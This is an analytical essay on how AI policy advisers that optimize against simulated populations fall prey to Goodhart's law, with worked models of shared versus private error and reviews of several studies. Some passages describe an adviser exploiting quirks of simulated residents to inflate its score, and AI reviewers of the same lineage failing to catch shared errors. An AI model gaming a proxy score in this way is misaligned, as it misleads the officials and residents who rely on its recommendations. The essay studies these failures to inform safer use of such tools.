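# Optimization pressure and the errors that AI policy advisers share with simulated populations

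## AI policy advisers, simulated populations and Goodhart's law

An AI policy adviser is a system, usually a large language model with some software around it, that proposes policies and revises them to raise a score. The score often comes from a simulated population, a set of artificial people whose responses to a proposal stand in for the public's. Yan, Dai and Nie (2025) point out in *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* that the surveys, hearings and focus groups governments already use are slow and costly. An adviser can query a simulated population as often as it needs to.

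Any simulated population will be wrong about some policies. An adviser that searches for the highest score tends to choose policies that the simulation overrates, and an adviser that shares the simulation's training tends to overrate them too. Economists call a general form of the first problem Goodhart's law.

### Simulated people

Most simulated populations consist of personas, which are short descriptions of people given to a language model with the instruction to answer as each person would. *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes one of the more careful versions. Researchers interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave a language model a person's full transcript whenever it answered for them. These agents matched people's answers on the General Social Survey, a long-running poll of American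 attitudes, 85% as accurately as the same people matched their own answers two weeks later.

That is a good result, but it covers questions that pollsters have asked for decades. Predicting responses to a policy that nobody in the city has lived under is harder.

### The loop

Take a city that wants to charge drivers for entering its centre, and that hands the design to an adviser.

1. The adviser drafts a charge: the fee, the hours, the exemptions, what the revenue pays for, and the name.
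2. Each simulated resident receives the draft and answers in character, with a verdict and some reasons. A nurse on night shifts objects that no bus runs at 5 a.m.
3. A program turns the answers into one number, such as the share of residents who approve or the average welfare they report. This is the simulated score.
4. The adviser takes in the score and the complaints, and revises. Night-shift workers get an exemption.
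5. After a fixed number of rounds the adviser recommends whichever draft scored highest.

The city cares about true welfare, meaning how well the charge would serve the real people who live with it. Usually nobody can observe that before the city adopts the charge, and even afterwards nobody learns how the rejected drafts would have worked. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) argue in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* that this is why the ordinary machine-learning test, comparing predictions with outcomes, does not work for policy simulations.

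Yan and colleagues built this loop for Chicago, except for the revision step. They combined three levels each of transit fare, sales tax and driver fee into 27 proposals, and had a language model vote on them as a representative of each of the city's 77 community areas. When OpenAI's GPT-4o voted, a proposal with a 1% sales tax, a 75-cent fare and a 50-cent driver fee won all ten runs. When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet voted, that proposal won four runs and a version with half the sales tax won the other six. After the researchers added local facts about income, spending and transit use to the prompts, the two models no longer shared any winning proposal. At least one model must therefore be wrong about Chicago, but the study has no survey of residents to show which.

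A blind spot is a kind of policy that a model regularly scores wrongly, and congestion charges could easily be one. Stockholm introduced a charge as a trial in January 2006, and *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) tracked public opinion of it. Among people with an opinion, the share who would vote for the charge rose from 34% just before the trial to 53% four months in and 68% by 2011. (*Long‑Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges*, a working paper on Stockholm and Gothenburg, records a slight decline after later revisions.) Eliasson found that beliefs about the charge's effects had barely changed, which suggests that most people didn't come round because they saw traffic thin out. Support more than tripled from its low point even among people who thought the charge did nothing. A simulated resident would have missed most of this shift if it had weighed costs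 and benefits sensibly, or if it had taken its views from newspapers, where 39% of articles on the subject before the trial were negative and 3% positive.

The way a simulation runs can also cause errors. *From Survey Personas to LLM Agents* (2026) simulated attitudes to transport policy, including a ban on new combustion-engine cars from 2035. In its baseline scenario, the agents drifted towards higher support from round to round, and the level of support depended strongly on the language of the prompt. A city that simulated its residents for a few more rounds could find more support for the same charge.

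Search strength is how hard the adviser optimizes. One can measure it by the number of candidates the adviser tries, the number of rounds of revision, or how far its proposals have moved from what it would have written without a score to optimize. The simplest kind of search is best-of-n, which draws n drafts, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. The Chicago experiment was a weak search, over 27 candidates. An adviser with a day of computing time could try many thousands.

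### Degrees of shared lineage

Two models share lineage when they have a common origin. For an adviser and the residents it consults, it helps to separate four degrees.

- Same model. One language model drafts the charge and also plays the residents. This is the cheapest arrangement. The prompts differ but the blind spots largely coincide.
- Same developer or base model. A base model is a network that has learned to predict text and that developers then train further for particular uses. The adviser and the residents might be two such descendants, or two products of one company with similar data and methods.
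- Overlapping training data. Different companies built the two models, but both learned from much the same public web, including the same newspaper coverage of congestion charges.
- No common origin. The residents come from, say, a travel-demand model that economists fitted to household surveys. Errors can still coincide here if both sides absorbed the same mistaken research, though nothing guarantees it.

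The ordering is a rough guide to how many errors two models share. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that models agreed on wrong answers more often when they shared a company or an architecture, but that models with neither in common also agreed often. Outsiders can also misjudge how closely two models are related. In that study, two models from different companies, with no publicly stated link, gave the same answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

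### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a regularity in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." *On the strength of goodhart's law* (Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi) quotes the popular version, that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can go wrong, using "goal" for what a regulator wants and "metric" for what the regulator can measure. In the city's case, the goal is true welfare and the metric is the simulated score.

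Regressional Goodhart requires only noise. Suppose each draft's score equals its true welfare plus a random error. The top-scoring draft is then probably good, but probably also lucky. If the errors vary as much as the real differences between drafts, and both follow a bell curve, about half of the winner's lead over the average draft is luck. This luck is present even when the adviser chooses between two drafts, and it grows as the adviser tries more. On average, the winner is still better than an average draft, but worse than its score. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that this effect occurs with every inexact metric. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, an essay on the same scheme, accepts this for unconstrained optimization but classes it as an avoidable mistake, since someone has to decide to optimize that hard.

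A long search adds extremal Goodhart. The simulation may be roughly right about fees between $5 and $15, because the model was trained on years of arguments about such fees. After two hundred revisions, the adviser is proposing a $60 fee that changes every ten minutes and pays each household a weekly dividend. No text about real cities describes anything like it, and the pattern that held for ordinary charges may not hold there. Manheim and Garrabrant give the analogy of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. A weak search seldom reaches proposals this unfamiliar unless the city starts with an exotic one.

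Causal Goodhart arises when the adviser changes something that affects the metric but not the goal. For example, an adviser that renames a congestion charge can gain approval without making buses run faster. Eliasson describes how people without a settled view of congestion pricing base one on a familiar issue, so they see an "environmental charge" more favorably than a "road toll". Causal Goodhart can appear after a single revision, though extreme interventions usually do more damage than mild ones.

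The number of vehicles entering New York's toll zone is a real metric with a similar weakness. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) reports that weekday entries to the tolled part of Manhattan from March to mid-September 2026 were 3.4% lower than in the same period of 2025. Evidence on speeds inside the zone is mixed. The city's yellow-taxi indicator fell to 6.5 mph, its lowest reading on record, while a working paper based on Google Maps estimated that speeds were about 11% higher than they would have been without the toll. Vehicle entries to the core of Manhattan have fallen by about a quarter since the late 1990s, yet taxis there still slowed through the 2010s. An adviser told to minimize entries could succeed without making traffic inside the zone any faster, because speed also depends on how far vehicles drive once they are inside.

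Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with a different aim. A taxi company that knew the city tested its policies on simulated residents could tune its own proposal against the same public model before submitting it. This can happen on the first day, and its severity depends more on the company's effort than on the adviser's search. Manheim and Garrabrant also include cases where a regulator creates the problem by rewarding the metric, as in the (possibly legendary) story of colonial officials who paid for dead cobras, which led people to farm them. A city that gives an adviser the simulated score as its objective creates the same incentive. The adviser can exploit any quirk of the simulated residents that raises the score, even without intending to deceive.

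*LOGIGEN* (2026) reports a similar effect outside policy. It trained an AI agent to handle requests from a simulated user played by another language model. When the simulated user's replies varied little, the agent's reward rose quickly, but its performance with a different model as the user improved for a while and then declined. Policy drafts might follow the same pattern because they would also be optimized against simulated people, though this is an inference.

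### Searching a simulation and consulting one

A simulation with a blind spot may do little harm when planners only use it to evaluate drafts they have already written, because most of those drafts fall outside the blind spot and get fair scores. Searching for high-scoring policies removes that protection, because the search favors policies in the blind spot, where the simulation gives undeservedly high scores.

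*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small numerical example about training language models that applies directly here. Suppose ordinary drafting produces only three kinds of charge. Draft A comes up 49% of the time and has a true welfare of 0.9 and a simulated score of 0.62. Draft B also comes up 49% of the time and has a true welfare of 0.6 and a simulated score of 0.48. Draft C comes up 2% of the time and has a true welfare of 0.4 and a simulated score of 0.64.

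The score correctly ranks A above B, and its correlation with true welfare across ordinary drafts is about 0.88, so it would pass a validation study on typical drafts. But C has the highest score, so best-of-n recommends C whenever the sample includes it.

| Drafts tried | Chance that the adviser recommends C | Expected true welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.84 |
| 19 | 32% | 0.74 |
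| 100 | 87% | 0.47 |

A little search helps because it usually finds A, and the best number of drafts is four. The city's gain is gone by nineteen drafts, and at a hundred the city would do far better picking a draft at random. The simulation is equally accurate in the first and last rows.

Real drafts do not come in three kinds, and further optimization need not be harmful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes a result that further optimization becomes useless, and then harmful, as extreme errors become more common relative to extreme true values.

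The damage is harder to notice when a blind spot makes simulated residents underrate a policy than when it makes them overrate one. If they underrate a congestion charge, as Stockholm's real residents did in 2005, the adviser drops the idea in an early round and the city council never sees it. An overrated draft does reach the council, where someone might object.

### Why the adviser's agreement is weak evidence

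The city could have the adviser review its own recommendation, but how much the review should reassure the city depends on how likely the adviser would be to object if the simulation were wrong. Suppose the adviser and the simulation both learned from text in which dividends go with public approval. That association would lead the adviser to propose the weekly dividend and the simulated residents to approve it. It would also shape the adviser's review, so even a detailed explanation of why the dividend is popular would be weak evidence that real residents would like it.

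An AI adviser can catch a simulation's private errors, which only the simulation makes, but it will miss the errors it shares with the simulation. As *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) notes, a reviewer with the same weaknesses raises the count of reviewers "without adding another line of defence." Buying the adviser from another company helps less than one would hope. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), an audit that included OpenAI and Anthropic models, found signs on a small set of hard science questions that confident mistakes partly coincide across companies. It concluded that agreement between model families is not itself evidence of correctness. That is a little too strong, since agreement between models with mostly private errors is some evidence. But a city would need to know whether the models'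 errors are mostly private or shared, and it cannot learn that from the agreement alone.

Search makes this worse. A randomly chosen draft is unlikely to fall in a blind spot, so a weak review does little harm. After a long search, the recommended draft may well fall in one, and the review is the last check before the council votes. What happens to true welfare as the adviser searches harder? At a given search strength, how does true welfare change as the adviser and the simulated residents share more of their lineage?

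## How search strength and shared error combine: a worked model

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) named the tendency for luck to inflate a winning score. In their simplest example, three projects are each worth zero. An analyst estimates each project's value with an error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then picks the project with the highest estimate. That estimate averages 0.85, so the analyst should expect the project's value to fall short of it by 0.85.

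The curse weakens only slowly as the options' true values move apart. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixes a simulation error that made it weaken too quickly in the original paper. When the three true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first reported, even though the analyst picks the best project 73% of the time.

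This analyst has only one set of errors to worry about, while a city with an AI adviser and a simulated population has two overlapping sets, one from each.

### Shared and private error

The model that follows is an original illustration, and no study supplied its numbers. Suppose the true welfare V of the adviser's drafts follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, so that a draft with V = 1 is one standard deviation better than the average draft. The simulated residents give each draft the score

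S = V + C + Es

and the adviser, asked for its own opinion, gives

A = V + C + Ea.

C is the error that the simulator and the adviser share, and Es and Ea are their respective private errors. All three are normally distributed with mean zero, independent of each other and of V. C has variance 0.8 and each private error has variance 0.2, so each model's total error has the same variance as true welfare, and four fifths of that error variance comes from C.

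The adviser tries n drafts and recommends the one with the highest S. Let m be the expected maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve, which is 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The winning score averages m × sd(S), and sd(S) here is √2, or about 1.41. With bell curves, each ingredient contributes to the winning score in proportion to its variance, which gives:

- expected true welfare = m / sd(S)
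- expected overstatement = m × (var C + var Es) / sd(S)

| Drafts tried | Simulated score | True welfare | Overstatement | Overstatement that the adviser's review reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 0.46 |

True welfare rises with each row of the table. A city that chooses from 1,000 drafts gets a policy about twice as good as it would get from ten, but it expects that policy to be twice as good as it is.

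The last column comes from asking the adviser to review the winning policy. The adviser makes the same error C, so its rating averages about 4.1 and differs from the simulator's only because of the simulator's private error. A city that treated the gap between the two ratings as the size of the mistake would mark the policy down by a tenth, when it should mark it down by half.

The review reveals a fraction var Es / (var C + var Es) of the overstatement, which is one fifth here, however many drafts the adviser tries. Trying more drafts therefore makes the overstatement larger, but the proportion that stays hidden depends on how much of the error variance is shared. The hidden part is 0.87 at ten drafts and 1.83 at a thousand. If only half the error variance were shared, it would be 0.54 and 1.15.

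In this model, the simulated residents alone determine which policy is recommended, so shared error does not by itself make that policy worse. If the city also uses the adviser's score, selecting on the average of A and S, the selected policy's true welfare rises by 2.6%. It would rise by 15% if the errors were the same total size but wholly private.

### Rare policies in the blind spot

Under a bell curve, enormous errors are about as rare as enormous successes, but errors from a blind spot need not follow that pattern. Suppose that one draft in a thousand (q = 0.001) would do harm, yet simulated residents score it above every ordinary draft. Like draft C in the earlier example, such a draft wins whenever it is in the sample. The chance that 100 drafts include at least one is 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%.

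That calculation assumes the adviser has no particular tendency to propose such policies. An adviser that shares the simulated population's error will tend to propose them more often, say L times as often, so the expected number of harmful drafts is about n × L × q. If L is 10, which is a guess, then with 100 drafts the expected number rises from 0.1 to 1, and the chance of at least one harmful draft rises from 9.5% to 63%.

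To see the effect on welfare, we assume that the harmful policies have a true welfare of −2 and that the ordinary drafts follow the bell-curve model.

| Drafts tried | True welfare, no blind spot | Blind spot, L = 1 | Blind spot, L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.06 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.41 | −0.62 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | −0.42 | −2.00 |

Shared lineage now lowers true welfare at every search strength. It also makes welfare peak at fewer drafts, about ten when L = 10 compared with about seventy when L = 1.

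In the bell-curve model, true welfare never falls as search increases, because half of any winning score is true welfare, whether the score is 2 or 20. With a blind spot, a score of 2 is still a good sign, but a score higher than any ordinary draft could reach is a warning. More search makes such high scores more likely.

The city can add a checker that catches a fraction r of the harmful drafts, leaving about n × L × q × (1 − r) of them. A checker with r = 0.9 exactly offsets L = 10 and brings the risk at 100 drafts back to 9.5%. If the adviser then tries 1,000 drafts because the process now seems safe, the risk returns to 63%. A checker with much the same blind spot might catch only a fifth of the harmful drafts, leaving a 55% risk at 100 drafts. Running it again would help only if its misses were random.

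### Heavy-tailed error

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this contrast. They model the score as true utility plus an independent error and examine the average utility of options that score above a threshold as the threshold rises. If extreme errors become rare fast enough, as they do under a bell curve, this average rises without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common, and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of utility, the average falls back to that of an unselected option, because an extreme score then most likely comes from an extreme error on an ordinary option.

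So independent heavy-tailed error makes the search useless, but the policy the search selects is no worse on average than a random draft. For the search to select below-average policies, as in the blind-spot table, errors have to be especially large for bad policies.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives a rough rule for errors with very heavy, power-law tails: if the score's correlation with the goal is ρ, selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.9, the limit is about the top half, or the best of two. At 0.99, it is the best of seven. Picking the best of a hundred would require a correlation of 0.99995, which no survey could establish for a simulated population. In the bell-curve model, more search always helps, even though the correlation is only 0.71.

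Thin tails are not enough for safety either, if error depends on true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which mediocre options get bell-curve errors with a standard deviation of 2, and very good and very bad options get no error. The highest scores then go to mediocre options, and their average utility tends to zero as selection gets stronger. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives an example in which worse options tend to have larger errors. The goal then falls to its minimum, and it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. When goal and error both follow bell curves, though, Majka and El-Mhamdi find that the goal keeps rising even if the two are correlated, provided the goal varies more than the error.

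The nearest evidence on which case describes a simulated population concerns reward models, which learn from human preferences to predict what output people would like. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 texts with one such model and found a roughly normal distribution, which suggests light-tailed error. But other researchers have seen true performance fall as they optimized against reward models, and Kwa and colleagues think dependence between error and utility explains this. Ordinary samples are also unlikely to reveal rare blind spots. A validation study of 100 typical drafts would have about a 90% chance of missing a blind spot that affects one draft in a thousand.

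Heavy tails also undermine the common practice of limiting search by penalizing KL divergence, a measure of how far an optimized model's outputs have moved from the original distribution. Kwa and colleagues show that if scores are heavy-tailed, a model can reach any average score with almost no KL divergence by very rarely producing outputs with extremely high scores.

A related post, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, suggests capping how much more likely any single action can become, which still yields positive utility. Best-of-n already has such a cap, because it makes no draft more than n times as likely as before. The chance of recommending a blind-spot policy is therefore at most n × L × q. To keep that chance at or below 5% with q = 0.001, an adviser could try up to fifty drafts if L = 1, but only five if L = 10.

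### Why validated models still promise gains that do not exist

Even a good validation study may not settle this. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show that the optimizer's curse, which they call the winner's curse, persists despite the usual checks. They reviewed 55 papers in *Management Science* that fitted a model to data, optimized a decision with it and reported the improvement. In 53 of them, the reported improvement was a model's prediction, and in 35 that prediction came from the same model that had chosen the decision.

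To measure how large a false gain can be, Bastani and colleagues built a synthetic world in which no real gain was possible. It copies the problem of an agency that places refugees in 43 American locations and wants as many as possible to find work. A refugee's traits and location each affect the chance of a job, but the two do not interact, so moving people around cannot raise total employment when every location is full. Bastani and colleagues trained prediction models on 33,000 synthetic refugees and optimized the placement of 1,000 more. Boosted decision trees, the method used in a well-known refugee study, predicted a gain of around 60%. Published estimates based on real data range from 22% to 75%.

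A toy example from the same paper, recast here as a congestion charge, shows how an accurate model can do this. The benefit rises steadily with the fee up to 95% of the highest fee under consideration, then drops to zero. An analyst with unlimited data from randomly chosen fees fits a straight line, which misses by about 13% of the peak benefit in a typical case. Because the line slopes upward, the analyst recommends the highest fee and promises 97.5% of the peak benefit, but the city gets no benefit at all.

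Suppose the city hires a second analyst, who has never met the first and collects fresh data. The second analyst fits the same line and confirms the result. In the terms of the model above, their error is entirely shared, though they have no data in common. Bastani and colleagues state that the evaluation can be biased whenever the errors of the proposing model correlate with those of the evaluating model, even when the evaluator learns from a completely independent sample. The same applies to two language models that have similar tendencies but come from different training runs.

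Model-based gains can still be real. *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the real refugee data with a method that needs no prediction model. It counts only the refugees whom the agency happened to place where the algorithm would have placed them, and gives more weight to the less likely placements. On the original data, where 33.7% of refugees had found work, the prediction model estimated a gain of 13.2 percentage points and the weighting method estimated 14.2. On newer data, the figures in the main comparison were 8.4 and 4.3.

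Bansak and colleagues find no evidence of a winner's curse, and they suggest this may be because their models pull extreme predictions towards the average. That seems a fair reading, but the 95% interval around the estimate of 14.2 runs from −0.4 to 28.8, so the true gain could be much smaller.

The city could not run this check on a new congestion charge. The check works because the agency had placed real refugees almost at random, so some of them already lived where the proposed assignment would have sent them.

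### What statistical corrections remove

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink every estimate towards a prior expectation. In the bell-curve model the right amount of shrinkage is one half, which turns the winning score of 4.58 into the correct 2.29. But calculating that amount requires knowing the total error variance, including the shared part.

Suppose the city estimates the error from the disagreement between the adviser and the simulated residents. The difference A − S has a variance of 0.4, so the city attributes 0.2 to each model and concludes that 90% of the variation in scores is real. It then shrinks 4.58 to about 4.1, and 1.83 of the overstatement remains.

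Most of the published corrections also target noise. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compares several for randomized experiments. Each treatment's average result is an unbiased estimate of its value, but picking the highest average biases the winner's estimate upward. No correction does best everywhere. When treatments differ a lot, the uncorrected estimate is fine. When they are similar, cross-fitting does best. It chooses the winner on one half of the data and estimates its value on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates.

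Berman and colleagues also distinguish how much the chosen option is overstated from regret, the loss from not choosing the best one. At 1,000 drafts in the bell-curve model, the best draft has a true welfare of 3.24 and the city gets 2.29, so regret is 0.95. Correcting the winner's score afterwards makes the city's forecast more realistic but does not reduce the regret.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested corrections for overstated scores in language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small set of test items. With 16 items, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out items. With 256 items, it was 1 to 5 points higher. Shrinking each accepted gain according to the estimated noise removed most of the average overstatement, but left errors of −8.5 to +5.8 points in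 particular settings because all the candidates shared that error. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 fresh items removed the average bias, but a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

Hu and Tang's fresh items worked because they came with correct answers. A fresh batch of simulated residents comes from the same simulator, so it also contains C. Asking real residents about the final draft is closer to Hu and Tang's check, but only to the extent that people can judge a charge they have not yet lived with, and Stockholm's residents could not do that very well.

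### Where the model's assumptions fail

The bell-curve model treats the drafts as independent. But revisions of one charge resemble each other, as the rewrites in Hu and Tang's experiments did, so a hundred revisions are equivalent to fewer than a hundred independent draws. Both the gain and the overstatement would therefore be smaller than in the table.

The model also assumes that later drafts are as good on average as early ones. Hu and Tang found that only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first were improvements. They show that if every proposed change is slightly harmful, a loop that keeps whichever version scores better on a fresh noisy test will gradually make the draft worse, even though each accepted change looks like a gain. Their main experiments, which reused the same test items, did not confirm this decline. In the setting where they had expected it, four of eight runs ended below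 the starting point.

The least realistic assumption seems to be that the adviser's own ratings of ideas don't affect what it drafts. If it considers ten ideas for each draft and submits only the one it rates highest, the shared error causes the drafts that reach the simulated residents to be overrated by 0.87 on average, before anyone has searched on the simulated score.

The 80:20 split between shared and private error is arbitrary. So is the assumption that errors stay the same size, when they probably grow as drafts become less familiar. Disagreement between the adviser and the simulator can be used to estimate the private errors, but estimating the shared error requires real people's responses to the same policies that both models have scored.

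## Drafting policy with simulated stakeholders

The Chicago experiment left out the revision step, but several research groups have built loops that include it. These loops differ most in how much information they use from real people.

### A whole consultation in one prompt

*Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025), a commentary from the American policy research organization RAND, describes the simplest version of this approach. RAND researchers wrote a language model prompt that describes a metaheuristic, a search method from operations research, the mathematical study of planning problems. The search starts with some solution, tries incremental changes and moves to versions that improve on it.

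1. The prompt sets out the policy's objectives, the available resources and the risks to reduce, and it describes a cast of virtual stakeholders.
2. The virtual stakeholders evaluate the current draft against their main concerns and suggest improvements.
3. The model accepts the suggestions that raise overall satisfaction of the requirements, and writes a new set of provisions.
4. The stakeholders evaluate the new provisions, and the cycle repeats.

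RAND tried using simulated stakeholders to draft a strategy for reducing violent crime. The result was substantially more detailed, and more in line with the evidence, than what the model wrote when asked directly for a strategy, though RAND's commentary does not describe how the researchers judged either quality. The researchers also thought the drafts were a better starting point for discussion than a blank page or the status quo. These are low standards, and none of them involves real stakeholders or crime rates. RAND calls the work a very small pilot and considers the drafts suitable only for starting a discussion within a larger process that people run.

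One model here drafts the policy, plays the stakeholders and decides which suggestions count as improvements, so the adviser and the simulated population are as closely related as they can be. The LLM Economist, a simulated tax system, also runs its planner and its population on one model. The prompt also ties proposing to scoring more tightly than best-of-n does, because the stakeholders who ask for a change then rate the draft that contains it. Suppose the model overrates youth curfews. A virtual parent suggests one, the model accepts it because it expects satisfaction to rise, and the virtual parent approves of the new draft. The error would survive any number of rounds unless the model also imagined a stakeholder who objected.

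RAND's *The Well-Tempered AI Assistant for Policy Processes* (2025) presents its method as a first step towards combining AI with operations research. RAND expects better results from more sophisticated heuristics, AI agents, more detailed stakeholders and more specialized knowledge. The first two would mainly strengthen the search. The other two could make the simulation more accurate, provided the detail comes from real people or outside records and not from the model. A city that adopted only the first two would strengthen its search without correcting the simulation's errors.

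### Residents built from interviews

In *Benchmarking LLMs for Community Governance Simulation with Life-history Narratives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 92 long-term residents of a Chinese urban community for about two hours each. They recorded the residents' life stories and their answers to 50 questions on local matters, such as parking and who should pay for a new elevator. A language model then answered as each resident after reading that person's story and some of their answers to other questions.

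The best of 18 models, prompted this way, got 49.7% of the remaining answers exactly right, compared with about 21% for guessing. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on some of the residents' answers, and it reached 51.6%. A model that gets about half the individual answers wrong can still estimate a neighborhood total well if its errors cancel. But one model simulates all the residents, so if it overrates cost-sharing, it will probably shift many of their answers in the same direction, and those errors won't cancel.

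In the Onelink-Community system, simulated residents answer a questionnaire about a proposal, which an operator writes or has a language model draft. The system then reports on how acceptable the policy is, where friction might arise, whether it seems fair and what to revise. The next version starts from that report. The operator decides when to stop and which model to use, since the system can run on any language model. An operator who uses the same model for the questionnaire, the residents and the report has recreated RAND's arrangement with better-informed stakeholders.

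The interviews ground the simulated residents in real people's answers, but only to questions the researchers had already asked. Chen and colleagues tested whether the simulated answers matched the real ones, but not whether real residents preferred the revised policies.

The main gain from fine-tuning was lower cost. The small model completed the whole evaluation for 0.41 yuan, against 6.54 yuan for the best prompted model. Chen and colleagues note that one round of policy evaluation can easily need tens of thousands of simulated answers, and that repeated revision multiplies the number, so a poor local administration could use such a tool only if the cost were low. This benefit brings a risk, because the same budget now pays for sixteen times as much search with hardly any improvement in accuracy. In the worked model, if one draft in a thousand is harmful, going from 10 drafts to 160 raises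 the chance of including a harmful one from 1% to 15%, even if the adviser has no special tendency to propose such drafts.

### Proposers that are not language models

In *PolicySim*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) built a loop for social media, where a policy is a rule about which posts people see. To simulate users, they trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on Twitter data from 2020. They trained it first to imitate what real users had done, and then to prefer the real response over alternatives that the original model had generated. The trained model chose the same action as the real user about 66% of the time, up from 61% before training.

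The proposer is a contextual bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly picks options, such as "show this post to this user", and observes a reward. It balances picking options that look good against trying options with little data. One small neural network predicts an option's reward, a second estimates how far that prediction falls short, and the algorithm picks the options with the highest sum of the two. Both networks learn from the simulated users' reactions after each round.

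For one goal, the reward is high when users engage with posts from people who hold opposing views, and low when their reactions are toxic. A language model infers the users' views, and a classifier, Perspective API, rates toxicity. In Huang and colleagues' simulation, the share of interactions that crossed viewpoints rose from 4% to 56%, while toxicity fell. For the other goal, limiting misinformation, the simulated share of misinformation fell from 40% to 24%.

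The first experiment was about anti-abortion legislation. On a scale from −1 (against) to 1 (for), the simulated users' average view was 0.01 with no learned intervention and 0.38 when the bandit chose the interventions. The reward did not depend on that difference. If real users responded the same way, a platform that wanted only to get opponents talking would have shifted opinion on abortion.

The bandit learns about people's reactions only from the simulated users, so it learns their errors too, even though the two have separate origins, which ought to be the safest arrangement. A trained bandit would be useless as a second opinion on the simulator because it has learned to predict the simulator's score. A reviewer with a separate origin is useful only if it has also learned from something other than the simulation.

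Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, searched a far larger space with a score that comes partly from people. Members of the public suggested 31 measures against AI-driven political manipulation, such as requiring news publishers to disclose their use of AI. Any combination is allowed, which gives over two billion possible policies. A genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines high-scoring candidates, looks for good ones. The score adds up three things:

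- perceived harm reduction, for which a language model rewrites short stories about the harm as if the measures were in force, and a model aligned with lay people's ratings scores the change
- cost, which the researchers rated themselves
- public support, which members of the public rated

The human raters cannot share the language model's blind spots the way a second language model could. The harm score can still mislead because, as Barnett and colleagues stress, it reflects perceived harm, not actual harm. A story in which media-literacy lessons work will score well whether or not such lessons work in reality. Barnett and colleagues, too, offer their results as a starting point for deliberation.

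| System | Who proposes | Who scores | Shared lineage | Search | Data from outside the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's prompt | Language model | The same model, as stakeholders | Same model | Repeated revision in a small pilot | Objectives and stakeholder descriptions in the prompt |
| Onelink-Community | Operator, using the system's report | Simulated residents | Depends on the operator's choice of model | As many revisions as the operator wants | Interviews with 92 residents |
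| PolicySim | Bandit algorithm | Simulated users, a language model and a toxicity classifier | None at first, but the bandit learns only from the simulation | Ten-round simulations, ranking many user–post pairs each round | Twitter data from 2020 |
| Barnett and colleagues | Genetic algorithm | Language model, researchers and the public | None with the algorithm | Over two billion possible combinations | Public suggestions and ratings, expert costs |

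### A deliberation that had already happened

None of these projects checked what a real public later thought of the policies it recommended. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, came closer by simulating a public that had already deliberated. In 2017, a South Korean citizens' panel considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organizers surveyed the panel before it received any information, after it studied the materials, and after a three-day discussion session.

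Jang and colleagues built 498 agents for each of six language models, giving each agent the age, sex, province, occupation and party affiliation of a real respondent. The agents gave an opinion, read summaries of both sides' arguments, and discussed the question in groups of six for three rounds. The table shows the share in favor of resuming construction among those who took a side. The last column is the simple average of the six models' figures.

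| Stage | Real panel | Six models, range | Six models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before information | 57.0% | 28.7–89.0% | 54.8% |
| After reading | 59.3% | 34.0–63.3% | 45.5% |
| After discussion | 59.2% | 30.6–49.1% | 41.5% |

Running the simulation longer made the models' errors more alike. At the start the models were badly wrong in different directions, so their average came within about two points of the panel, perhaps by luck. By the end all six models, which come from four developers, had a majority for halting construction, and the average was almost 18 points too low. A government that ran the simulation with one company's model and checked it with another's would have got the same wrong answer from both.

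Very little of this movement depended on discussion. When the agents saw only their own earlier turns, the final shares were within 9 points of those in the debates. Ignorance of the outcome does not explain the mismatch with the real panel. When asked directly, all six models correctly stated that the panel had recommended resuming construction, and giving the plant a fictional name brought no model more than 2 points closer to the panel. Jang and colleagues also told the agents their respondents' real first answers. This brought the final shares closer to the panel's, but mostly because the agents adopted the side they were given.

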